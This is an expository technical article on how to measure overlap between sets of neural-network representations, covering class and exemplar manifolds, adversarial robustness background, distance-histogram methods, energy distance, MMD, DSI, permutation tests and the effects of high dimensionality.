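# Measuring overlap between classes of internal representations in neural networks

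## What are the sets being compared, and what does overlap mean?

A neural network that classifies images passes each image through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the representation is a point, so a thousand photographs of cats make a cloud of points and a thousand photographs of dogs make another. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience measure how much these clouds overlap because later layers can separate cats from dogs more easily when the clouds are well apart. Another reason is that the clouds' positions may help explain why a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a network label a cat as a dog.

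A measurement of overlap depends on which sets of representations are compared and how overlap is defined. Two sets can overlap under one accepted definition and be entirely separate under another.

### From one input to a cloud of points

The geometric description of these sets comes from neuroscience. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) start with N neurons responding to a picture of a dog. The N responses form a vector, which is a point in N-dimensional space. If the dog turns or comes closer, the point moves. The points from all possible views of the same dog form what they call a perceptual manifold. The same description applies to artificial networks, with unit activities replacing neural responses.

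A network has a different set of representations at every layer, so any statement about overlap must specify the layer. The last layer before the output is a common choice. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) use it in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* because the network makes its final classification through a linear readout of that layer, which is a weighted sum of the layer's activities for each class.

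Two kinds of point cloud matter most, and Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) use both in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. A class manifold holds the representations of many different inputs that share a label. They used 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 50 photographs in each class. An exemplar manifold holds many representations of one input. For these they made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 photographs. Most of the spread in a class manifold comes from differences between the inputs, such as between one cat and another, while the spread in an exemplar manifold comes only from the alterations, from random noise inside the network, or from both.

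Most image classifiers have no noise, so an unaltered photograph produces the same representation every time and gives a single point. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes how the response of biological neurons to a repeated stimulus varies from trial to trial, so that each stimulus corresponds to a cloud whose size and shape depend on that variation. Dapello and colleagues studied networks that imitate this by adding random noise at an early layer. In those networks, a clean photograph also has a cloud, and one can ask how far it overlaps with the cloud of altered copies. Without noise, one can ask only whether the clean photograph's point falls inside the cloud of altered copies.

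The term "manifold" is used loosely here. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space when viewed closely enough. Chung and Abbott acknowledge that neural data often don't meet this definition, because the data are noisy and experimenters sample so few points. For the same reason, Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, describes samples that cluster near an underlying surface without lying exactly on it. In practice, researchers measure a finite cloud of sampled points.

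This use of "manifold" has spread to research on language models. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a set of representations as one manifold and tracks its shape as the model reasons. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) instead uses the word for the curve that representations trace as a character count increases. This is closer to the mathematical meaning, and it involves no classes that could overlap.

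### Attacked inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a network misclassifies it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies creating such inputs as an evasion attack, which takes place after training.

The limit is written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 allows each colour value in an image to change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the total change across the whole image, measured as straight-line distance.

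The experiments repeatedly use two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in one step, using the network's gradient to choose a direction that raises its error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit on total change whenever a step exceeds it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried at a given ε. Testers usually run several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports an ensemble score in which an image counts as correct only if the network correctly classifies the clean image and every attacked version. This score can fall but not rise as testers add attacks, so it is an upper estimate of accuracy under the worst possible change.

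In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 attack-resistant networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The most robust network correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The averages across the 98 networks were 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary network correctly classified 99.5% of clean images.

Attacks at a small ε often fail, so a cloud of attacked copies may contain many images that the network still classifies correctly. Strictly, these images are not adversarial examples, although papers commonly call the whole cloud adversarial.

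### Which cloud against which

Overlap between a network's representations of the clean and attacked versions of one photograph can help it resist the attack. If the representation of an attacked cat photograph falls where noise alone might have put the clean one, later layers receive no information that distinguishes the two, so the attack can do little to change the network's answer. Overlap between the representations of cats and dogs is harmful, because later layers then lack information they need to classify the photographs correctly.

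Dapello and colleagues found that adding more noise increased both kinds of overlap. A linear classifier became worse at separating clean from attacked versions of an image, and the class manifolds became harder to separate. Accuracy on clean images also fell. Readers therefore can't judge a network's robustness from a report that its representations "overlap more" unless they know which sets the researchers compared. Comparing attacked images of cats with clean images of dogs measures overlap between classes, even though some of the images are attacked.

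### Four senses of overlap

The simplest sense is region overlap, where some part of the space belongs to both sets. This is probably what most people picture, but it cannot be measured directly because two finite samples of continuous activities will almost never contain exactly the same point. One has to infer the regions from the sampled points.

Shared mass asks how much probability two distributions have in common. Where the two densities are p and q, *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (2022) defines the overlap as the integral of the smaller of the two at each point:

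overlap = ∫ min(p, q) = 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no shared mass.

Overlap in this sense determines the lowest error a classifier can achieve. When two classes are equally common, the best classifier picks the class with the higher density at each point, and it errs when the point comes from the other class. Its error rate is therefore 1/2 − TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the classes. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) restates this standard result. If TV is 0.8, the classes share a fifth of their probability mass, and no classifier can get below 10% error.

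Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* that computing the overlap exactly is intractable in general, even when both distributions are fully known and have independent coordinates. They give an efficient approximation for that case, but someone studying a network has only samples, with coordinates that depend on one another.

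Two sets have hull overlap when their convex hulls intersect. A set's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains it. In the plane, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can separate two finite sets exactly when their hulls do not meet. Chung and colleagues build their theory on this equivalence. A hyperplane that separates the sets also separates their hulls, because every point in a hull is a weighted average of points in the set and so lies on the same side as they do.

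Later work often drops the distinction between a cloud and its hull. Chou and colleagues define a class manifold as the hull of its points, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) treats it as a convex set. That makes sense for a linear readout, which cannot exploit a hollow or a bend in a cloud, but it is a poor way to test whether the clouds themselves touch.

Neighbour mixing measures how often points in one set have nearest neighbours in the other. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) computes the share of points in one set that lie closer to some point of the other set than to any other point of their own. The result depends on direction, so the share of trucks whose nearest neighbour is a car need not equal the share of cars whose nearest neighbour is a truck. In that study, some car points fell within the region of trucks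 and, to a lesser extent, of buses.

Shared mass implies region overlap, and region overlap implies hull overlap, but the reverse is not true in either case. Neighbour mixing is not part of this ordering because it depends on how densely the sets are sampled.

### Two interlocking crescents

A small example in the plane shows how much the senses of overlap can differ. The upper crescent is the top half of a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and the lower crescent is the bottom half of an equal circle centred on (1, 0.5). Each has one tip inside the hollow of the other, and the smallest gap between them is 0.5. The crescents share no region, and so no mass.

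The convex hulls of the two crescents intersect. The left tip of the lower crescent is at (0, 0.5), halfway between (−0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, 0.5), which are both on the upper crescent. If those two points are on the same side of a straight line, the tip is on that side too. So no straight line separates the crescents, although a curved boundary can separate them without error.

With 50 evenly spaced points on each crescent, every point has a neighbour on its own crescent about 0.06 away and none from the other crescent within 0.5, so there is no neighbour mixing. If the crescents stay where they are but each has only five evenly spaced points, including the tips, neighbours on the same crescent are about 0.77 apart, and four of the five points on each crescent have their nearest neighbour on the other crescent.

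Cruder measures also give a nonzero overlap here. The survey *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) describes one that divides the range the classes share on each feature by the total range they cover, then multiplies these ratios across features. For the crescents it gives 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11. It compares the boxes around the sets, which contain even more empty space than the hulls.

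Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, study two rings in three dimensions, threaded through each other like links in a chain. The rings never touch, but no plane separates them. Unlike the crescents, which can slide apart within their plane, the rings can't be pulled apart in three dimensions without cutting one.

Ren and Lim prove that a plain feedforward ReLU network with layers three units wide cannot make the rings linearly separable, however many layers it has. Extra width or skip connections remove the obstacle. They also estimated linking between the classes of CIFAR-10 and found that more strongly linked pairs tended to be harder for the more limited architectures. This is some evidence that the difference between touching regions and touching hulls matters outside toy examples.

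### Disjoint, partly overlapping and nested

Two sets are disjoint if their regions have no part in common. They partly overlap if their regions share some part but each also extends outside the other. One set is nested in another if its whole region lies inside the other's.

One set can lie entirely inside the region covered by another and still share little mass with it. If one set of points is spread evenly over a square of side 1, and another over a square of side 2 that contains it, only a quarter of the second set falls inside the smaller square, so the shared mass is 1/4. In ten dimensions, the same construction gives 1/1024. If the two sets are equally common, a classifier that assigns everything inside the small cube to the inner set would then err about once in 2,000 cases, even though no hyperplane could separate the sets.

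The usual measures test different senses, and some do so only indirectly:

| Measure | Sense of overlap it tests |
|---|---|
| Histograms of distances within each set and between the sets | Region overlap, by inference from the distances |
| Total variation distance | Shared mass |
| Error of a linear classifier on points kept out of its training | Hull overlap, with some tolerance for stray points |
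| Manifold capacity, the number of manifolds per dimension that a hyperplane can typically split into two groups | Hull overlap, across many manifolds and labellings |
| Share of points with a nearest neighbour in the other set | Neighbour mixing |
| Dimension or width of each set | None directly; larger sets are harder to separate |

Dapello and colleagues rely mainly on the linear classifier. They scale its error so that 0 means complete separation and 1 means chance performance, which they read as complete overlap. On the crescents, this measure would show some overlap even though the regions have none. They acknowledge that linear inseparability is only one description of overlap, and add a second analysis based on the distances between pairs of points.

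## How do pairwise distances tell disjoint, overlapping and nested sets apart?

The distance between two points is a single number, so distances can be plotted on one axis even when the points come from a layer with a thousand units and can't be plotted themselves. To compare sets A and B, we sample points from both at the same layer and compute three groups of distances: between each pair of points in A, between each pair in B, and between each point in A and each point in B. With 50 points in each set, there are 1,225 distances within A, 1,225 within B and 2,500 between the two. We then compare the histograms of the three groups.

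The distance is usually Euclidean (straight-line), so units whose activity varies widely contribute most to it. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023), a review of 118 ways of comparing datasets, mentions one remedy, standardising each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation across both samples. The rescaled distances no longer match the geometry that the next layer receives, so researchers should state whether they standardised.

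### Reading the three histograms

Dapello and colleagues explain how to read the histograms in the supplement to their paper:

- If the sets are disjoint, neither within-set histogram overlaps the between-set histogram.
- If the sets partly overlap, the within-set histograms partly overlap the between-set histogram.
- If one set encloses the other, the mode (the most common value) of the distances within the enclosing set is larger than the mode of the between-set distances.

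In the nested pattern, points from the same set can be farther apart than points from different sets, because two points on opposite sides of a large cloud are farther from each other than either is from a small cloud in the middle.

Dapello and colleagues illustrate the rule with drawings of two clouds but don't prove it. They add that the clouds overlap more when the between-set histogram overlaps more with one of the within-set histograms. They applied the method to clean and attacked versions of the same image in networks with added noise.

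### Why the rule works

The rule follows, at least on average, from a short calculation. Let Σ_A and Σ_B be the covariance matrices of sets A and B, and let δ be the vector from one centre to the other. The trace tr Σ_A is the sum of the variances of the coordinates, which equals the mean squared distance from a point of A to the centre of A. The same holds for tr Σ_B and B.

Take two independent points of A. The difference between them is the first point's deviation from the centre minus the second point's deviation. Squaring it gives two squared deviations, each with mean tr Σ_A, and a cross term that averages to zero because the points are independent. For one point from each set, the gap between the centres adds |δ|². The mean squared distances are therefore:

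within A = 2 tr Σ_A

within B = 2 tr Σ_B

between = tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B + |δ|²

These formulas hold for clouds of any shape, provided the variances are finite. The between-set value is the average of the two within-set values plus |δ|², so it can't fall below that average, and at most one of the within-set values can exceed it. The value within A exceeds it exactly when

tr Σ_A − tr Σ_B > |δ|²

In words, the nested pattern appears when A is more spread out than B by more than the squared gap between their centres.

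The table gives the root mean square (RMS) distances, with the modes in brackets, for three pairs of Gaussian clouds in the plane: one disjoint, one overlapping and one nested. Each cloud has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the trace of its covariance matrix is twice its variance along one axis.

| Standard deviations of A and B | Gap between centres | Within A | Within B | Between |
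|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 2 (1.4) | 2 (1.4) | 10.2 (10.1) |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 (1.4) | 2 (1.4) | 2.83 (2.3) |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 6 (4.2) | 2 (1.4) | 4.47 (3.2) |

With a gap of 10, the histograms barely overlap. About one within-set distance in 8,000 is longer than 6, and about two between-set distances in 1,000 are shorter than 6. With a gap of 2, the between-set distances still tend to be longer than the within-set distances, but the histograms overlap substantially. In the last pair, the between-set distances are generally shorter than those within A and longer than those within B.

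In the last pair, B is nested in A only approximately, because Gaussian clouds have no edge. The radius around the shared centre that contains 95% of the cloud is 2.4 for B and 7.3 for A.

The modes and the RMS distances come in the same order for all three pairs, so a calculation about mean squares supports a rule about modes. In a real sample, changing the bin width of a histogram can move its tallest bar, so the mean or median is more stable to report.

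The nested sign is evidence of nesting, but it can be absent when sets are nested and can appear when they only overlap. Suppose A fills a disc of radius 5 evenly and B fills a disc of radius 1, with their centres 3.8 apart. The small disc lies entirely inside the large one, since 3.8 + 1 is less than 5. The RMS distances are 5 within A, 1 within B and 5.24 between them, so the sign is absent because the between-set distance is larger than the distance within A. If the radii are instead 2 and 1 and the centres are 1.1 apart, the small disc sticks out slightly, but the sign is present because the RMS distance is 2 within A and 1.93 between the sets. The sign is most reliable when the enclosed set is near the middle of the enclosing one.

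### What identical histograms guarantee

Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński (1996) proved in *Reducing multidimensional two-sample data to one-dimensional interpoint comparisons* that if all three distance distributions are the same, the two sets have the same distribution. This result is the theoretical basis for comparing sets by their distances. Matching within-set distributions are not enough, because they also match perfectly in the first row of the table, where the clouds are far apart.

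The theorem has several conditions, which Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch (2025), in *Extending Characterizations of Multivariate Laws via Distance Distributions*, collect in one place:

- The sampled points are independent, and each set has a probability density, f for A and g for B.
- The distance is continuous and never negative, and it is zero only between a point and itself. Shifting both points by the same amount leaves it unchanged, and multiplying both by a number a multiplies it by |a|.
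- The integrals of f² and g² are finite.
- The function u(y) = ∫ g(x + y) f(x) dx is well behaved at y = 0. Its average deviation from u(0) over a small ball around zero must vanish as the ball shrinks.

According to Stolte and colleagues, the condition on u holds, for example, if one of the densities is bounded or continuous. They also note that the theorem holds for discrete distributions in general.

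The proof uses only very small distances. Let V(t) be the volume of a ball of radius t. The probability that two points of A lie within t of each other is the integral, over all positions x of the first point, of f(x) times the probability that the second point falls in the ball around x. When t is small, f hardly changes across the ball, so that second probability is about f(x)V(t). The same reasoning applies to the other two kinds of pairs:

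P(distance within A < t) ≈ V(t) ∫ f²

P(distance within B < t) ≈ V(t) ∫ g²

P(distance between < t) ≈ V(t) ∫ fg

If the three distance distributions are identical, the three probabilities are equal for every t. Dividing by V(t) and letting t shrink to zero gives ∫ f² = ∫ g² = ∫ fg. Then

∫ (f − g)² = ∫ f² + ∫ g² − 2 ∫ fg = 0

A squared function can have a zero integral only if it is zero almost everywhere, so f and g are the same density.

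However, very close pairs are rare in high-dimensional spaces. Two points from a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions lie within 0.1 of each other less than once in a thousand trillion pairs. No realistic sample of representations contains the distances that the proof relies on.

Biswas and Ghosh show in *A Nonparametric Two-Sample Test Applicable to High Dimensional Data* that, with Euclidean distances, the distributions are the same if the three mean distances are equal. This version is more practical for neural networks because it requires finite means but no density. Many networks use ReLU units, which output exactly zero for some share of inputs, so their representations have no density.

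The mean *squared* distances from the earlier derivation don't have this property. Suppose A has variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, B has variance 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, and they share a centre. The clouds form a cross, but all three mean squared distances are 10.

#### The 2025 extension

Betken and colleagues extend the theorem to distances that break the rule about shifting and scaling. Instead, they require that as balls around different points shrink, the ratios of their volumes stay within fixed bounds. They also require that the densities not fluctuate too much inside small balls and that certain integrals be finite. They again prove the result by comparing the probabilities of very small distances. The extension covers the Canberra distance, which adds up relative differences between coordinates and is popular in genetics and ecology, and distances measured along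 a smooth, closed, curved surface.

The result for curved surfaces is relevant to representations because researchers often compare them by the angle between their vectors. Scaling every representation to length 1 puts them all on a sphere, where the angle between two of them is the distance along the surface. The extended theorem then applies, provided the sets have densities on the sphere with finite squared integrals. It doesn't apply without the scaling, because the angle between two different vectors is zero when they point in the same direction.

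Real histograms are never exactly identical, so it also matters what nearly identical ones imply. Betken and colleagues measure the discrepancy with cumulative curves, which give the share of distances below each value. They take the largest vertical gap between the within-A curve and the between-set curve, then add the corresponding gap for B. If this total is Δ, the space has k dimensions and the densities don't change too steeply (technically, they are Lipschitz continuous), then for an ordinary distance such as the Euclidean one

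∫ (f − g)² ≤ C Δ^(1/(k+1))

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on Δ. In general, the exponent is β/(α + β), where α describes how fast the volume of a ball grows with its radius and β describes how smooth the densities are.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If Δ is 0.02, the bound is 0.14C in one dimension, 0.68C in nine and 0.96C in 99, and C also depends on the dimension. In a layer with hundreds of units, the bound therefore guarantees little about how similar the densities are, even when the histograms are almost identical.

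### Summaries in a single number

Researchers often want one score per pair of sets so they can compare many layers or networks. Three common scores combine the same three groups of distances in different ways.

The *energy distance* uses the means. If X and X′ are independent points of A, and Y and Y′ are independent points of B, it is

2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where E stands for the mean. Some writers use the name for the square root of this quantity. Stolte and colleagues report that it is never negative and that it is zero only when the distributions are identical, provided the means are finite. The same is true if one raises every distance to a power between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the property fails. The formulas for mean squared distances show why: the traces cancel, and only 2|δ|² remains, so the score detects a gap between the centres and nothing else.

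A common sample formula also counts the zero distance from each point to itself. With 50 points, this lowers the mean within-set distance by 2%, and the score is positive even for two samples from the same distribution.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) replaces distances with similarities. A function K, called a kernel, scores how alike two points are. A typical choice is exp(−|x − y|²/2h²), which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width h determines how quickly it falls. The squared discrepancy is

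MMD² = E K(X, X′) + E K(Y, Y′) − 2 E K(X, Y)

The signs are the reverse of those in the energy distance because K is large for close pairs. With this kernel, MMD² is also zero only when the distributions are identical. When h is very small, only very close pairs contribute, and MMD² becomes nearly proportional to ∫ (f − g)², the quantity in the proof above.

The score depends strongly on the kernel width h. For the nested Gaussian pair in the table, MMD² is 0.20 with h = 1 and 0.01 with h = 10. MMD values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same kernel on data of the same scale.

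The *distance-based separability index* (DSI) compares whole distributions of distances. *A Novel Intrinsic Measure of Data Separability* (Guan and Loew, 2021) defines it using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. DSI is the average of the KS distance between the within-A and between-set distances and the KS distance between the within-B and between-set distances, so it is half of the Δ in the error bound above. It is near 0 when the sets have the same distribution and near 1 when they are far apart. With more than two classes, the paper compares each class with all the others combined and averages the results.

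In tests on pairs of two-dimensional shapes with 1,000 points per class, DSI was 0.97 for two well-separated blobs, 0.46 for one class surrounding another in a ring, 0.36 for two crescents, 0.05 for two spirals wound around each other and 0.006 for two samples from the same square. The spirals don't overlap, and a nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors on them. A DSI near zero therefore shows that distances within and between two sets have similar distributions, but not that the sets overlap.

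The number of distances grows with the square of the number of points, so large datasets are slow to process. Guan and Loew needed about 20 hours to compute DSI for the raw pixels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the result was 0.0945. Random subsets of 1,000 images took about 30 seconds each and gave an average DSI of 0.1043 (standard deviation 0.0049). The subset average is slightly higher at least partly because random differences between small samples also create gaps between the curves.

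### Why one average hides nesting

DSI is the average of the two sets' KS distances, so it can be the same for a small cloud in the middle of a large one and for two equal-sized clouds side by side. For the nested Gaussian pair, the KS distance is 0.21 for the enclosing set A and 0.53 for B, which gives a DSI of 0.37. Two clouds that each have a standard deviation of 1 and whose centres are 2.34 apart also have a DSI of 0.37, because both KS distances are 0.37.

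The KS distance has no sign, so even the two separate KS distances don't show whether the distances within a set tend to be longer or shorter than the between-set distances. In the nested pair, the distances within A tend to be longer, since 52% of them are shorter than 5.1, compared with 73% of the between-set distances. The distances within B tend to be shorter, since 87% of them are shorter than 2.8, compared with 33% of the between-set distances. Researchers who report DSI should therefore give both KS distances and the direction of each difference.

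A simple measure that also shows which kind of distance tends to be longer is the probability that a random within-set distance is no longer than a random between-set distance. It is 0.5 if neither kind tends to be longer, and a value below 0.5 indicates that the set encloses the other. The next table compares this measure with the other scores for the Gaussian pairs.

| Standard deviations and gap | Energy distance | KS distance for A, for B | DSI | P(within ≤ between) for A, for B |
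|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, gap 10 | 16.7 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 1 and 1, gap 2 | 1.58 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| 1 and 1, gap 2.34 | 2.09 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 3 and 1, gap 0 | 0.84 | 0.21, 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36, 0.83 |

None of these scores can replace a measure of how much mass two distributions share. The nested pair and the equal pair with a gap of 2 both share about 32% of their mass, but their DSIs differ. The equal pair with a gap of 2.34 matches the nested pair's DSI but shares only about 24% of its mass.

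The energy distance has a related weakness, which Biswas and Ghosh analyse in detail. It adds the mean between-set distance minus the mean within-A distance to the mean between-set distance minus the mean within-B distance. When one set encloses the other, these two differences have opposite signs and partly cancel. In the nested pair they are −1.35 and 2.19, which sum to only 0.84.

In a simulation, Biswas and Ghosh drew 20 points from each of two normal distributions with the same centre and variances of 1 and 1.3 per coordinate. As the number of coordinates d grows, the distances divided by √d approach 1.41 within the first set, 1.61 within the second and 1.52 between the sets. Subtracting each within-set value from the between-set value gives about 0.10 and −0.10, which nearly cancel, with a sum of less than 0.01. A test based on that sum performed poorly even with 500 coordinates.

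They solve this by squaring the two differences before adding them. The power of the resulting test, the share of trials in which it detected the difference, rose to 1 as they added coordinates. For the Gaussian pairs in the plane, the new score is 6.6 for the nested pair and 1.3 for the equal pair with a gap of 2, while the energy distance ranks them in the opposite order.

The new score is half the sum of the square of the energy distance and the square of the difference between the two mean within-set distances. When the sets differ only in the position of their centres, the second term adds only noise, and the energy-based test did better in simulations of this case. Squaring also removes the sign of that difference, so the score can't show which set encloses the other.

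### Testing whether a difference is real

Even two samples from the same distribution give somewhat different histograms, so one needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. Standard tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two groups by ranking all their values together, give wrong answers when applied to the distances because they assume independent values, and the distances depend on one another. With 50 points in A, each point takes part in 49 of the 1,225 distances within A, so if a single point is far from the rest, all 49 are long. The 1,225 distances therefore contain much less information than 1,225 independent measurements would.

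Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch (2024), in *A Two-Sample Test Based on Averaged Wilcoxon Rank Sums over Interpoint Distances*, work out how much points shared between distances affect a rank test. The test estimates the probability that a within-set distance is no longer than a between-set distance, using only comparisons in which the two distances have no point in common. But different comparisons often share a point, and these shared points account for most of the estimate's variance in large samples.

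The size of the effect depends on how often two comparisons that share one point have the same result when both sets come from the same distribution. If sharing a point made no difference, the results would match half the time. Betken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the probability of a match is between 1/2 and 2/3, and they estimate it at 0.539 for a ten-dimensional normal distribution.

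For two sets of 50 points from this distribution, that small excess over one half makes the standard deviation, by their formula, about 2.6 times as large as an ordinary Wilcoxon test assumes. A researcher who set the ordinary test to give false alarms 5% of the time would get them about 45% of the time.

Betken and colleagues correct the variance with a formula that needs a value for the probability of agreement. Using its upper limit, 2/3, is safe but makes the test less sensitive. When they used the values they estimated for each distribution, the test gave too many false alarms in samples of up to 50 points, because the formula leaves out smaller terms that matter in such samples.

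They also applied the test to real data, the levels of small RNA molecules in 57 blood plasma samples, 30 from patients with lung cancer and 27 from patients with benign conditions. The results show why both sets need to be tested. They compared the distances within each group with those between the groups, using the six molecules that differed most between the groups. The test statistic was 2.15 for the benign group and −3.15 for the cancer group. The benign samples were closer to one another than to the cancer samples, while the cancer samples were farther from one another than from the benign ones. This is the nested pattern, with cancer as the enclosing set.

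With the top three molecules, the statistics were 1.50 and −2.62, and only the cancer comparison was significant. Testing only the benign group would have shown no significant difference. Betken and colleagues caution that pooling the six groups of samples into two may not make biological sense, but the statistical lesson doesn't depend on that.

Comparing between-set distances with the distances inside only one of the sets can miss a difference, however many points one collects. Suppose A has a standard deviation of 3, B has a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 4 apart. The RMS distance is 6 both within A and between the sets, and the probability that a within-A distance is no longer than a between-set distance is 0.52, so a comparison using only A would show almost no difference. The same probability for B is 0.91.

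#### Permutation tests

A permutation test deals with the dependence without a formula for the variance, and it works with any of the scores above. It has four steps:

1. Compute the score for the real sets A and B.
2. Pool all the points and randomly reassign the labels A and B, keeping the sizes of the sets the same.
3. Recompute the score with the new labels, and repeat many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled score is at least as large as the real one.

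If 12 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real score, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013, because the real labelling counts as one of the thousand. The method is valid because it shuffles points rather than distances. If A and B have the same distribution, every assignment of labels to the points was equally likely, and each shuffled score has the same kind of dependence between distances as the real one. Shuffling also takes fairly little computation, because the distances don't change and only need regrouping.

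According to Stolte and colleagues, permutation is the usual way to set the threshold for the energy distance. They also describe a 2019 test by Montero-Manso and Vilar that uses permutation to compare the full distributions of within-set and between-set distances instead of their means. Biswas and Ghosh use permutation for small samples and a large-sample approximation otherwise.

One can show how uncertain a score is by recomputing it on several random subsets of the points, as Guan and Loew did with eight subsets of each size. Resampling individual distances instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

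A permutation test checks only whether the two distributions are identical, so its p-value doesn't distinguish disjoint sets from overlapping or nested ones. A trained network's representations of cats and dogs almost certainly differ in some way, so with enough points the test will reject the null hypothesis however the two sets are arranged. For these classes, the size and direction of the two gaps are more informative than the p-value. The test is more useful for comparing clean and attacked versions of a single photograph in a noisy network, where the two distributions may be nearly identical.

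## When do pairwise distances give the wrong answer?

In two dimensions, the distances between points in a cloud vary widely. If the cloud is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, two points are 1.8 apart on average, and the standard deviation of these distances is 0.9. In 5,000 dimensions, the average distance is 100 but the standard deviation is still only about 1, so nearly all pairs are almost equally far apart. Statisticians call this distance concentration.

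Pairwise distances can become nearly equal in high dimensions because a squared distance is a sum with one term for each coordinate. The sum grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, d, while its random variation grows only like √d if the terms are largely independent. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points from a standard Gaussian in 300 dimensions. Most are near 25, and none is below 20.

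*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) concludes that concentration makes it hard to rank points by distance. But narrow distance histograms are easy to tell apart if they are centred in different places. Pairwise distances become unreliable when the gap between two sets shifts the between-set histogram by less than its width.

### A gap that the histograms hide

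Let A and B be sets of points drawn from two Gaussians in 5,000 dimensions, each with variance 1 in every direction, with centres 5 apart. In each coordinate, the difference between two points of A is normal with variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Over 5,000 independent coordinates, the squared distance has mean 10,000 and standard deviation √(8 × 5,000) = 200. The same holds for B. When one point is from A and the other from B, the gap between the centres adds 5² = 25 to the mean, making it 10,025, and the standard deviation hardly changes.

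The between-set histogram is therefore shifted by only an eighth of a standard deviation. All three histograms look the same on a plot, and DSI is about 0.05. Anyone judging by the histograms would conclude that the sets overlap almost completely.

The two sets share only about 1.2% of their mass. Along the line through their centres, each set has a standard deviation of 1 and the centres are 5 apart, so a hyperplane halfway between them is 2.5 standard deviations from each centre and misclassifies 0.6% of points. The other 4,999 directions don't help identify which set a point belongs to, but they account for nearly all of the distance between any two points.

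For clouds of this kind with a gap of g,

shift of the between-set histogram, in standard deviations = g² / √(8d)

error of the best hyperplane = Φ(−g/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The dimension appears only in the first formula. To keep the shift constant as d grows, g² has to grow like √d, so the gap has to grow like the fourth root of d. The hyperplane needs only a constant gap.

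| Dimensions | Histogram shift at a gap of 5, in standard deviations | Gap needed for a shift of 4 standard deviations | Error of the best hyperplane at a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 8.9 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 15.9 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 28.3 | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 50.3 | 0.6% |

The comparison puts distances at a slight disadvantage because it assumes that the direction of the gap is known. If we estimate it from the set means in 5,000 dimensions, the error is about 20% with 50 points per set and 0.8% with 5,000 points per set.

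Averaging the squared distances also recovers some information that is hard to see in the histograms. The mean squared distance between sets, minus the average of the two within-set means, estimates g², which is 25 here. With 50 points per set, this estimate varies by about 4 by chance, so a permutation test based on it would reliably detect that the sets differ, but it would not show how little they overlap.

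The same fourth root appears in work on nearest neighbours. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) treats each observed point as a true position plus independent noise in every coordinate. It proves that if the true distances grow more slowly than the fourth root of d, the noise makes the order of a point's neighbours random. If the difference between two true squared distances grows faster than √d, and no single coordinate contributes too much, the order is almost certainly right. The order can be right even when noise accounts for most of every distance, so the paper concludes, contrary to the common view, that concentration alone does not make distances meaningless.

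Their formula also applies to the two Gaussian clouds if we treat each cloud's centre as the true position of its points. A point of A is then closer to a random point of A than to a random point of B only 54% of the time. With 50 points in each set, a point's nearest neighbour comes from the same set a little under 60% of the time, so a measure of neighbour mixing would be misleading too.

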